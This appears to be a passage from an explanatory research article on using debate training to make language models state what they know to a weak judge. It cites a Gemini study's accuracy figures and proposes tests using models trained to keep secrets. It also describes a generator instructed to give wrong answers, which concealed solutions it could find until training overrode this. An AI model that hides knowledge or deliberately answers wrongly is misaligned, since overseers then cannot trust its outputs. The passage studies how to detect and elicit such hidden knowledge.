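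Equal training is hard to arrange. In the Gemini experiment, only about half of each batch of debate training taught the model to solve problems, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. A fair test could match total computation in one comparison and the amount of practice at answering in another.

The two sets of questions would test the theory more directly. If debate works only through the judge's verdict, it should increase what the model states on questions where the judge can recognise the truth and do little on the others. A gain on both sets would suggest that the habit of stating what it knows carries over to questions the judge cannot assess. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with models trained to keep secrets, since they would know exactly what each model was hiding. They could then test whether debate reveals more than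 the simple trick of starting the model's reply for it.

None of the studies described above ran this experiment, though others may have. The Gemini study comes closest because it compared debate with single-model training under the same weak judge. It measured accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, but not how much knowledge a probe could detect that the model did not state. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, and debate kept accuracy near its peak for longer.

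One part of that study hints at the likely result. The researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, so it began by concealing solutions it could often find. Training overrode the instruction both with and without a critic, and with the standard judge each version recovered to about its usual peak. The reward for satisfying the judge was therefore enough to bring the answers out, even without a critic. However, the judge could solve about two-thirds of these problems unaided, so the experiment is weak evidence about answers the judge would not have recognised.
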